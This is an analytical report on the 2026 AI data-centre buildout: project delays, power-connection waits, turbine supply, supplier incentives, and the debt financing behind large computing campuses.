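| Sightline | About 140 projects worldwide due in 2026, 16 GW in total | Not online by the end of the year | 30–50% |
| SynMax | American projects due in 2026 | More than three months behind schedule | About 40% |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity in its own forecast for North America | A cut to that forecast over six months | About 1% to under 5% |

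Sightline Climate (2026) listed 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts that companies had announced since 2024. Of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026, only about 5 were under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, even though construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity, according to Latitude Media.

If 30% of the 16 gigawatts slipped, about 11 would still open, and if half slipped, 8 would. Just under 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, a record at the time, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Even with these delays, then, Sightline was forecasting that yearly additions would grow by between a third and nearly 90%. It had found only nine cancelled projects, so "delayed or cancelled" is a misleading summary.

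Delays on this scale aren't very unusual. According to the American Public Power Association, Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within the next four quarters have historically opened on time. About 28% were therefore late, which is almost the same as the lower end of Sightline's range.

SynMax used satellite images to find out when builders cleared land and laid foundations, then compared their progress with the promised opening date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which cites the *Financial Times*. One project, which SynMax calls DC01, was due on 30 June 2026. Its builders cleared land in September 2025, put up the first structures in March and were still working on the shell in late April. Fitting out the interior alone would normally take longer than the two months left.

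SynMax's most prominent examples were two OpenAI sites in Texas. Shackelford was planned as a campus of ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts, with delivery due in the second half of the year, but in early April only one building plot showed signs of development. At Milam, one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said work was on schedule.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in June, criticised the headlines and the data behind them. They argued that Sightline had missed much of what was being built, since the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction at their own sites. They also objected to counting projects that had never been likely to open in 2026. The company Energy Abundance, for example, had announced a 5-gigawatt campus with the first 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images showed no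 work at the site. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its near-term forecasts, so their failure doesn't change those forecasts.

This is a strong objection to the headlines, but it doesn't prove that builders were on time, because SemiAnalysis measured how much its own forecast had changed. If it had already assumed that a project would open a year late, the project could miss its promised date by a year without changing the forecast. A stable forecast can also be wrong, and this one can only be checked against the capacity that opens by the end of the year.

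Knuhtsen and colleagues admit that delays happen. One of their examples is a data centre in New Jersey that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries added two months. The shell went up fast, but installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer, and the full 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which is still quick by industry standards.

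All three firms sell data on construction projects, and each benefits if customers believe that public schedules are unreliable. Sightline's clients include utilities and energy investors. SynMax followed its findings by inviting readers to request a demonstration. SemiAnalysis advertises its paid data-centre model throughout its rebuttal, and blames the competing numbers on careless use of AI coding tools. These interests don't make the firms' satellite observations wrong, but they are a reason to be somewhat sceptical of how the firms describe one another's work. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the 30 to 50% figure again, this time from a firm called Currence. That report had the same 777 projects, 16 gigawatts due and 5 gigawatts under construction as Sightline's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

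### How the year turned out

The year isn't quite over, so there is no final count of late projects yet. The evidence so far suggests that many sites fell behind schedule while total construction still grew.

Three of the largest campuses added about 2 gigawatts of IT power between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026. Colossus 2 added about 1,010 megawatts, Abilene 620 and New Carlisle 410. The total is about a third of what Sightline had counted for the whole world in 2025. Demand kept up with the new supply. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main data-centre markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, despite record construction.

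Five gigawatt sites missed Epoch AI's forecasts, and SynMax's doubts about the Texas campuses also look justified. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* both show no IT power online in early July. Shackelford still had until December to meet its date, but finishing its ten buildings in under six months would be extraordinarily fast, given that the eight at Abilene took 13 months to open one after another. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) found that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies.

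Forecasters expect data centres to keep opening late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) predicted in May that only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. According to Business Report, the research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027. As of 4 August 2026, builders hadn't started clearing land for about 20 of those gigawatts. A project that broke ground that day and took the median 18 months would finish in February 2028, so SynMax expects only a little over 20 gigawatts to open in 2027.

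## How long it takes to obtain electricity

Meta's finished buildings at Hyperion may have no electricity until the end of 2028, while xAI, which brought its own gas turbines, had computers running at Colossus 2 in under eight months. The wait depends mostly on what is missing, and people use "power shortage" for at least four different problems:

- **Too little generation.** The region's power plants can't meet demand at the busiest hours.
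- **No grid connection.** The plants have electricity to spare, but the lines and substations can't carry it to the site, or nobody has yet checked whether they can.
- **Missing equipment.** The site is waiting for a transformer or a turbine.
- **No permission.** A regulator or local government won't let the owner connect, lay a gas pipeline or run generators.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and mainly lacks connections. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time. Money helps with some obstacles much more than others, since a rich buyer can outbid rivals for a turbine but often can't buy permission at any price.

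### From request to connection

A large new customer goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks for a certain number of megawatts at a certain site.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added, and look for lines and equipment that would overload.
3. The grid operator estimates what the upgrades would cost, and the developer decides whether to go on.
4. A second study works out the physical connection and produces another bill.
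5. The two sides sign an agreement, and the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades.

The studies are slow partly because they depend on each other. If one project drops out, its upgrades disappear from the simulation, and engineers may have to redo the studies for every project behind it in the queue. Works in Progress describes a wind farm whose bill for upgrades rose this way from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was operating. Projects often drop out because requests are cheap to file. Developers file them before they have customers, or file several for the same project in different places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

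*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives an American average of four years from request to delivered power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average. Another common figure, a median of five years for projects that opened in 2025, is for power plants rather than data centres, and is relevant here only because new plants have to supply the new data centres.

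These averages are consistent with the 16 months that Amazon needed at New Carlisle, which runs on grid power. Those 16 months are counted from when builders cleared the land, and a careful developer requests power well before then. The largest companies can also choose the few sites where the grid has spare capacity.

Texas has no meaningful average wait for electricity at the moment. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue of ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, and barred them from moving forward until the audit was complete. Customers had asked ERCOT for over 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

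Most of that demand will never exist. Oncor, the utility in Dallas, had requests from data centres for 293 gigawatts at the end of September, although its network has never carried more than 33.3 gigawatts. Oncor put only 45 gigawatts into the state's new process for large customers, and 10 of those were already connected, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026).

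The audit still held up serious projects. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported that ERCOT postponed its first joint study of large customers, which was meant to avoid the repeated restudies. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported that environmental regulators started reviewing data-centre permits again in November. Texas, which had been one of the easiest places to build, thus imposed a delay of about four months that no developer could pay to avoid.

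### Transformers, turbines and other people's orders

Long-distance power lines carry electricity at very high voltage, and transformers lower it to a level a site can use. Lovely reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers. A utility can therefore approve a connection quickly and still be unable to provide it until the transformers arrive.

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. Cleanview puts the lead time for their turbines at up to seven years. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives three to four years from order to operation. Much of the difference is probably the wait for a production slot. A manufacturer may have no free slot for the first few years, then need another three or four to deliver and install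 the turbine.

An order book shows when the next free slot comes up, but a buyer might get a turbine sooner by paying another customer to give up an earlier slot. Epoch AI thinks data-centre companies could buy many orders this way. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make about 85% of the world's large gas turbines, had a backlog into 2028 and said only a small portion of it was for data centres. AI companies can still take turbines from other industries, which makes turbine supply more like that of logic wafers than memory.

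Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. GE Vernova and Siemens alone planned to make more turbine capacity than that in 2026, about 42 gigawatts.

Buying out other customers has limits. A utility that needs a turbine to prevent blackouts may refuse to sell its place in the queue. Data centres already account for about 65% of Siemens's most recent orders, so AI companies would increasingly be outbidding each other. Each purchase also makes somebody else wait longer, since the number of turbines stays the same until factories expand. Siemens plans to expand from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to over 30 by 2028, but that is too late for a reward that has to work within two years.

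### What six months are worth

Companies accept expensive power because electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. Take one gigawatt of IT power, with another 30% for cooling and losses, running flat out all year:

1.3 million kW × 8,760 hours = 11.4 billion kWh

Running the site at full power would use $950 million of electricity a year at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Epoch AI's cost model. The model's own estimate is $590 million, which corresponds to an average draw of about 0.8 gigawatts. The computers and networking cost $26 billion. If they last five years, they lose $5.2 billion of value a year, between five and nine times the cost of the electricity. Tripling the electricity price would add $1.9 billion a year at full power, raising the total cost of owning and running the site by only about a fifth.

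How much extra a company would pay to start six months earlier depends on what the computing power is worth to it and whether it has already bought the machines. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of owning and running a gigawatt of computing power at $8.5 billion a year.

| Value of a year's computing | Gain if the machines would otherwise sit idle | Gain if the whole project would otherwise start later |
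|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion (equal to its cost) | $4.0 billion | Nothing |
| $12.75 billion (1.5 times its cost) | $6.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $17 billion (twice its cost) | $8.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

The middle column is half a year's value minus the $0.3 billion of electricity that idle machines don't use. This assumes that the machines become obsolete on the same date regardless of when they start. The last column is half a year's profit. A company that can postpone its chip order loses much less by waiting, and may get better chips. Rushing to spend on power therefore makes most sense for companies that have already committed to the hardware, or that expect computing power to be worth far more than it costs.

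The cost of getting electricity quickly also varies a lot. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an older Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that can run a one-gigawatt data centre. Crusoe's spending suggests a much higher price. Its buildings and gas plants together cost $8 to $10 billion more per gigawatt than a typical empty data centre, and the plants may account for the whole difference.

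In almost every row of the table, six months would not be enough to justify that spending. A full year doubles every figure, and would be enough if the machines were worth 1.5 times their cost and would otherwise sit idle. Crusoe also recovers some of the money because its plants can replace grid electricity for many years.

### Ways around the queue

Crusoe powered Abilene with gas turbines derived from jet engines. It applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt plant five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, and Texas approved it six days later. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and another 19 the following June. Small gas turbines without a steam stage take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, about half as long as a combined-cycle plant. In a few American examples cited by Epoch AI, the jet-derived type cost over 50% more. It also burns more gas for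 the same electricity because it wastes the exhaust heat.

Abilene has had problems with this approach. Cleanview, citing *The Information*, says the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment. Other developers have since copied Crusoe, and lead times for these turbines have also grown quickly.

**Rented generators.** When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Epoch AI says xAI rented gas generation before its grid connection was ready. Renting is the quickest option because the generators already exist. The first computers at Colossus 1 were running after four months. Even if rented power cost three times the grid price, six months of it would add about $950 million per gigawatt, less than a quarter of the cost of leaving the computers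 idle for that time.

xAI also saved time by running turbines before it had permits for them, which led to a dispute over what the Clean Air Act required. Other companies may not want to take that risk. The stock of generators for rent is also limited, and a sudden rush by every AI company would soon exhaust it.

**Engines and fuel cells.** Vantage, another OpenAI partner, ordered more than 670 piston engines, totaling 2.58 gigawatts, for the Shackelford campus in Texas. In New Jersey, Nebius and its partner secured 400 megawatts of engines from a Norwegian maker of cruise-ship engines, but by mid-2026 repeated attempts to get an air permit had failed. If the project can't qualify for a "minor" pollution permit, it will need a "major" one, which would take years.

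Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. OpenAI's partners plan to install 2.45 gigawatts of them at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The manufacturer, Bloom, used to sell mostly to sites that needed a few megawatts, and nobody has yet shown how fast or how cheaply a fuel cell plant this large can be built. In March 2026 the state's land office blocked the pipeline that would have supplied the gas, and Cleanview thinks a successful challenge by environmental groups could delay the project by years.

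**Solar panels and batteries.** One report cited by Epoch AI estimates that a large off-grid solar plant with some gas backup would take "around 2 years". It allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, so two years is the best case. Epoch AI counts five gigawatts of panels as equal to one gigawatt of steady supply. At 30 square kilometres per gigawatt of panels, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan.

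Batteries are cheap compared with leaving computers idle. At the $115 per kilowatt-hour that Bye gives for late 2024, enough batteries to supply a gigawatt for ten hours would cost $1.15 billion plus installation. But batteries only store electricity, so they suit a site that has plenty of power at most hours and too little when demand peaks.

**Cutting demand at peak hours.** Grids are built to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A study cited by Epoch AI found that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they used 0.25% less electricity over the year, through partial cuts spread over about 85 hours. A 1% cut would make room for 126 gigawatts.

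Agreeing to such cuts is by far the cheapest way to get power sooner. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing costs about $21 million per gigawatt, and the site could avoid that loss by switching to batteries. Epoch AI thinks a data centre that also builds its own solar supply could wait two years instead of the usual five to seven for solar power.

Spare power plants don't help a site whose local line is too small. Grid operators also need to be sure that the data centre will switch off when asked, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how well this works at close to 100 gigawatts. When PJM, which runs the grid in thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., proposed mandatory cuts if too few sites volunteered, data-centre companies objected. In August 2026, PJM was nevertheless preparing new rules for cutting off data centres, according to Patel (2026), in *PJM Widens Response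 to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. American utilities already let some customers connect early if the utility can interrupt their supply when the grid is strained, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

Local opposition can block any of these options, or the data centre itself. The board of Loudoun County in Northern Virginia voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

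### Is power really the main limit?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing power. Epoch AI disagreed in December 2025 and expected power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction.

Epoch AI notes that American electricity supply has barely grown for decades. Real electricity prices have also stayed flat, which suggests that customers didn't want much more, though critics take the slow growth as proof that the country can't build power plants. Epoch AI then assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, a deliberately high figure, and adds up how much power each option could supply. Since chips cost about ten times as much as power, it expects companies to pay whatever these options cost.

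The last step is convincing, but the supply figures are less so. Epoch AI counts over 200 gigawatts of new gas turbines by 2030, but that is worldwide output. American customers have recently provided 20% to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue. If they received the same share of the turbines, they would get 40 to 80 gigawatts, and grid planners would rely on only 80% of that at peak hours, or 32 to 64 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that solar would add 40 gigawatts. The total is 72 to 104 gigawatts, and AI would have to take nearly all of it.

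Other customers also want that electricity. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that data centres make up only about half of the growth in demand. So Epoch AI's conclusion depends heavily on buying turbines from other users or on data centres agreeing to cut their demand.

Evidence from grid operators in 2026 is mixed. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission modelled the PJM grid and found that, in the worst case, it would run short of power on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times what PJM's planning standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

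But forecasts of demand are very unreliable. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of generating capacity. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that later in November, PJM's own market monitor wanted it to delay its main auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. A predicted shortage that can shrink by a factor of ten is poor evidence of a hard limit, although forecasts may have fallen partly because some developers gave up when they couldn't get power.

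Analysts who follow individual projects are more pessimistic than Epoch AI. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that planned American projects needed 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but only a third were under active development. Its analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel said that utilities often lack the lines or power plants to serve such large customers quickly (Munis, 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that companies hope for.

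The best evidence against Epoch AI's view of "months — but not years" is its later forecast for Hyperion, which implies a wait of about 27 months for power. But Hyperion is a single campus, and Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 all reached a gigawatt within two and a half years, which fits Epoch AI's view much better.

Obtaining electricity seems to take months for the richest companies at the best sites, and much longer for an ordinary developer in Northern Virginia. Electricity doesn't seem to have been the tightest limit on the world's total AI computing capacity in late 2026. Memory makers had sold out and TSMC couldn't meet demand for its wafers, which would be unlikely if their customers had no electricity to run the chips.

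If a large reward somehow led chip factories to double their output next year, the new machines would need far more electricity than anyone has arranged, and few good sites would be left. Epoch AI's argument doesn't cover this case because it is about supplying 100 gigawatts by 2030. Even the faster gas turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, so new orders would help only towards the end of the second year. Until then, the extra power would have to come mostly from rented generators, turbines bought from other customers, and grid connections that allow the utility to cut the supply at peak hours.

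## Why suppliers and lenders do or do not respond to high demand

A data-centre owner who buys another customer's place in the turbine queue gets power sooner, but the purchase doesn't increase the number of turbines built. To build more, a manufacturer has to expand, and someone has to fund the expansion years before it pays for itself.

Supply response is how much more suppliers produce, and how soon, when buyers offer higher prices. Economists usually measure it as an elasticity, the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price. If memory prices rose 50% and factories made 5% more memory within six months, the six-month elasticity would be 0.1. If output were up 60% after three years, the three-year elasticity would be 1.2. The same industry can therefore have a low or high elasticity, depending on the period measured.

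### Prices move first

In the short run, the number of factories is fixed, so higher bids mostly raise prices and change who gets the goods. In September 2026, Oracle's customers were renewing GPU rental contracts at a 20% premium, according to a headline linked from 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Rents for older accelerators normally fall as better ones come out, so a premium on renewal suggests a severe shortage. But these GPUs were already running, so the higher price only determined who kept using them.

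Buyers of new hardware have had the same experience. Rising hardware prices added $25 billion to Microsoft's capital spending for the year, according to 见闻君's *科技巨头集体失血* (2026). Microsoft got no additional machines for that money. The figure covers all hardware, but scarce memory probably accounts for a large part of it.

High profits can pay for new capacity in the long run. Labour can respond sooner, because workers can change jobs faster than a company can build a factory. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean (2025) scale up from the 5,000 people working on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus and calculate that 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000. That is about 5% of America's 8 million construction workers, and good pay could attract many of them from other projects. Electricians would be harder to find, because the country has only 800,000.

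### The payback mismatch

A company that buys accelerators wants its money back within a few years. Patel, a podcaster, and Dean, a researcher who writes AI scenarios, assume that chips are worthless after three years because newer ones make them obsolete. Oracle's renewals suggest that chips can stay valuable for longer in a shortage. But even a seven-year chip life is short compared with the life of a factory that makes turbines, transformers or cables. Patel and Dean argue that, at ordinary profit margins, such a factory is worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

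Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and its investors want a 10% return. If demand lasts 20 years, the factory has to earn about $117 million a year after running costs. If demand lasts only three years and the factory is worthless afterwards, it has to earn $402 million a year. The owner may therefore be right not to build, even if an AI company correctly predicts three years of extraordinary demand.

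Turbine makers are cautious about expanding today more because they overbuilt once before than because they are ignorant of AI. In the early 2000s, electricity demand seemed about to soar, and GE, Siemens and others greatly expanded their factories. Demand then collapsed, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted some of them.

The chip industry has the same mismatch, even though it has plenty of money. Nvidia collects most of the profit now, while TSMC would own any surplus factories for decades. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year, and Patel and Dean estimate that Nvidia used about a fifth of its capacity in 2025. So roughly $6 billion a year of TSMC's investment supported some $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. This comparison overstates the gap, because Nvidia's revenue also has to pay for memory, packaging and staff. Still, Nvidia's earnings for 2025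 alone would have covered three years of TSMC's total investment.

### What a buyer can offer

Patel and Dean's remedy is for AI companies to pay suppliers "a couple of years of outrageous margins". The three largest turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from some 100 gigawatts of gas turbines, while investing around $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If buyers paid $200 billion, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment at that rate.

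AI companies could easily afford to pay more for turbines. For a site with one gigawatt of computers and 30% overhead, the turbines would cost an extra $1.3 billion, about what the company would lose if the computers sat idle for two months.

Higher prices alone don't guarantee that manufacturers will build more turbines. Manufacturers would also collect the extra money on turbines they were going to build anyway. Three companies control most of the market, so each has some reason to keep supply tight, since new factories would eventually bring prices down. A buyer would do better to pay a bonus only for additional or earlier turbines.

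A buyer can also pay in advance. For the $1 billion factory, an initial payment of $708 million would be enough, because three years of ordinary earnings would cover the rest, including the 10% return, even if every customer stopped buying after that. This moves the risk of a slump to the buyer, who has to provide the cash long before receiving any goods. An advance payment, like the one customers reportedly offered SK Hynix, can persuade a supplier to start building sooner, but construction still takes years.

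A buyer can guarantee purchases without paying anything upfront. It promises to buy the factory's output for 20 years at ordinary prices, which costs nothing extra if demand lasts. If demand ended after three years, the buyer would still owe the factory $117 million a year for the remaining 17 years, or about $2 billion in total.

Few AI companies can credibly commit for that long. Anthropic's draft documents for its stock-market listing showed more than $500 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026). That is over ten times its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in May 2026.

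Contracts therefore tend to cover only a project's early years. The cloud company Nscale has leased a Texas site for ten and a half years, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent, but only for the first five years (The Energy Mag, *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*). The start-up Volta is leasing a Norwegian campus for sixteen years, but its contract with Anthropic for the campus lasts six (The Next Web, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout*, 2026). Volta will need another customer for the computers or the space for the remaining ten years.

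### Why investors build in stages

Investors who are unsure about demand can build part of a project, see how it performs, and then decide whether to build the rest. Suppose a campus has two phases that cost $5 billion each. Each phase will be worth $8 billion if demand is strong, which has a 60% chance, and $2 billion if it is weak. The investors will know which after a year. Waiting until then to start the second phase reduces its value by $1 billion.

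| Gain, $ billion | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build both phases now | +6 | −6 | +1.2 |
| Build one, then decide | +5 | −3 | +1.8 |

Building in stages is better on average and halves the worst loss, but the company starts with only half the capacity even though both phases look profitable today.

But if a year's delay cost more than $2 billion, building everything at once would be better. So a reward of a given size gives investors more reason to build quickly if it goes to whoever finishes first than if it is still available later.

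Planning too cautiously can also leave companies short of computing power. According to Patel and Dean, the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, have repeatedly wanted more than they had planned for. If they planned for spending to grow 30% a year from 2025 but then wanted 40%, they would be about 20 gigawatts short in 2030.

### How Anthropic borrowed against its future rent

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then below $9 billion, so it couldn't pay for this out of its own income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for buildings to house them.

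A company set up for this one deal borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks, and other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz (2026). The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
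|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose the racks sold for $10 billion when the A lenders were still owed $24 billion and the B lenders $3.6 billion. The A lenders would get the $10 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $14 billion. The B lenders would get nothing, because they receive money from the sale only after the A lenders are repaid in full.

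Broadcom takes this risk because it profits from every TPU system that customers install. A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Some of that difference exists because A2 lenders are repaid first, so the guarantee is worth less than $660 million a year.

The racks are poor collateral if chips lose their value in three years, so lenders depend heavily on Anthropic's revenue and Broadcom's promise. If Anthropic repaid the whole debt in equal instalments over the five years, with the A1 class at about 5% interest, it would pay roughly $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but about 17% of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. Much of the financing was arranged before that jump, so lenders were counting on growth that hadn't happened yet.

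The lenders limited their risk by paying in stages. Epoch AI expects them to release the money in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. They therefore never have much more money at risk than the value of the racks they could seize.

For the buildings, a promise to pay rent turns into construction money like this:

1. A developer that already has a site, permits and access to power signs a long lease with Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will provide the space to Anthropic.
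2. Google agrees to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.
3. The developer sets up a project company, which borrows from investors on the strength of the future rent.
4. The project company spends the loan on construction.
5. As each building opens, Fluidstack starts paying rent, and the project company uses it to pay the interest and repay the loan.

TeraWulf is among the largest developers in the group, and its Lake Mariner project borrowed $3.2 billion for 378 megawatts. Fluidstack's lease there runs for ten years, with options to extend for another ten. The debt carries 7.75% interest, well above the A2 rate, even though Google guarantees the lease. Epoch AI suggests that lenders want compensation for possible construction delays, because Google's guarantee begins only when the lease does. Until then, they rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the buildings.

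The $15.2 billion for five projects with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power works out to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about the usual cost of a building with power and cooling but no computers. The amount per gigawatt ranges from $7.7 billion at Abernathy in Texas to $13.3 billion at two other sites, probably in part because some developers put in more of their own money.

Some of these loans are also shorter than the life of the buildings. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) reports that the Abernathy project offered five-year notes. If rent hasn't repaid them by then, the owners will need new lenders.

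### Is finance the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Its best evidence is the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's guarantee. Meta's Hyperion project also supports this view. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for $26 billion of construction debt. Meta got the money and the buildings but now lacks electricity.

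But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, since few borrowers increase their revenue fivefold within months. Guarantors can also take on only so much risk. Apollo (2026) describes the TPU deal as the first under a platform designed for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's maximum exposure in the first deal at $29 billion. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts could expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion, less whatever its customers had already repaid.

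Hyperscalers used to fund their data centres from their own profits, but they now need lenders as well. Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital spending) was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first negative quarter since it went public in 2004. Meta's turned negative in the third quarter, and its shares fell 7% in a day, although it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

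*AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (中财网, 2026) reports that analysts expected the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to −$64 billion in 2026 and −$186 billion in 2028. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and positive cash flow again by 2029.

Brill, who manages bond portfolios at Invesco, points out that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their yearly earnings have grown by $323 billion. This comparison makes the debt look easier to repay than it is, because those earnings are measured before depreciation and so leave out the cost of replacing chips as they age. That cost is very large for companies that are filling buildings with short-lived accelerators.

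Lenders are also charging more. By early November 2026, hyperscalers had borrowed $296 billion that year, compared with the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast. The bank expected another $440 billion in 2027. Highly rated AI bonds paid 1.48 percentage points more than Treasury bonds, while other companies' bonds of similar quality paid 0.77 points more, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026).

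This extra interest is not enough to stop many projects, though a lender's refusal to lend would hurt a project far more. If a company borrowed the entire $38 billion cost of a gigawatt, another 0.71 percentage points of interest would add $270 million a year, about 3% of the yearly cost of owning and running it.

Lenders are closer to refusing weaker borrowers. High-yield, or junk, bonds come from borrowers with low credit ratings. 董 reports that all four high-yield bond sales for data centres between July and the autumn were at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. Three large banks had become more cautious about data-centre loans. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders to Volta wanted high interest and a provision tied to credit ratings.

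Banks were also struggling to sell an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, which 高 says they were offering at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. A bank that can't sell its old loans has less room to make new ones. Even so, 董 reported that no major deal had yet had to be withdrawn.

Share investors also remained willing to provide capital. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

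Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still looks right for the growth already under way, at least for strong borrowers, but it is much less certain for the growth that a huge reward is supposed to produce. Analysts expect the four hyperscalers to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027, and doubling that would take another $1.2 trillion. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing in credit markets to total only about $685 billion that year. If the companies borrowed all the extra money, lenders would have to provide almost three times as much as the bank expects. A reward paid in cash up front would avoid this problem, but one paid only after the machines are working would not.

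### If demand disappoints halfway

When one customer drops a planned data center expansion, another may take it over. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026 after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Nvidia then paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit and helped court Meta as a tenant because Nvidia wanted the site to use its chips instead of AMD's.

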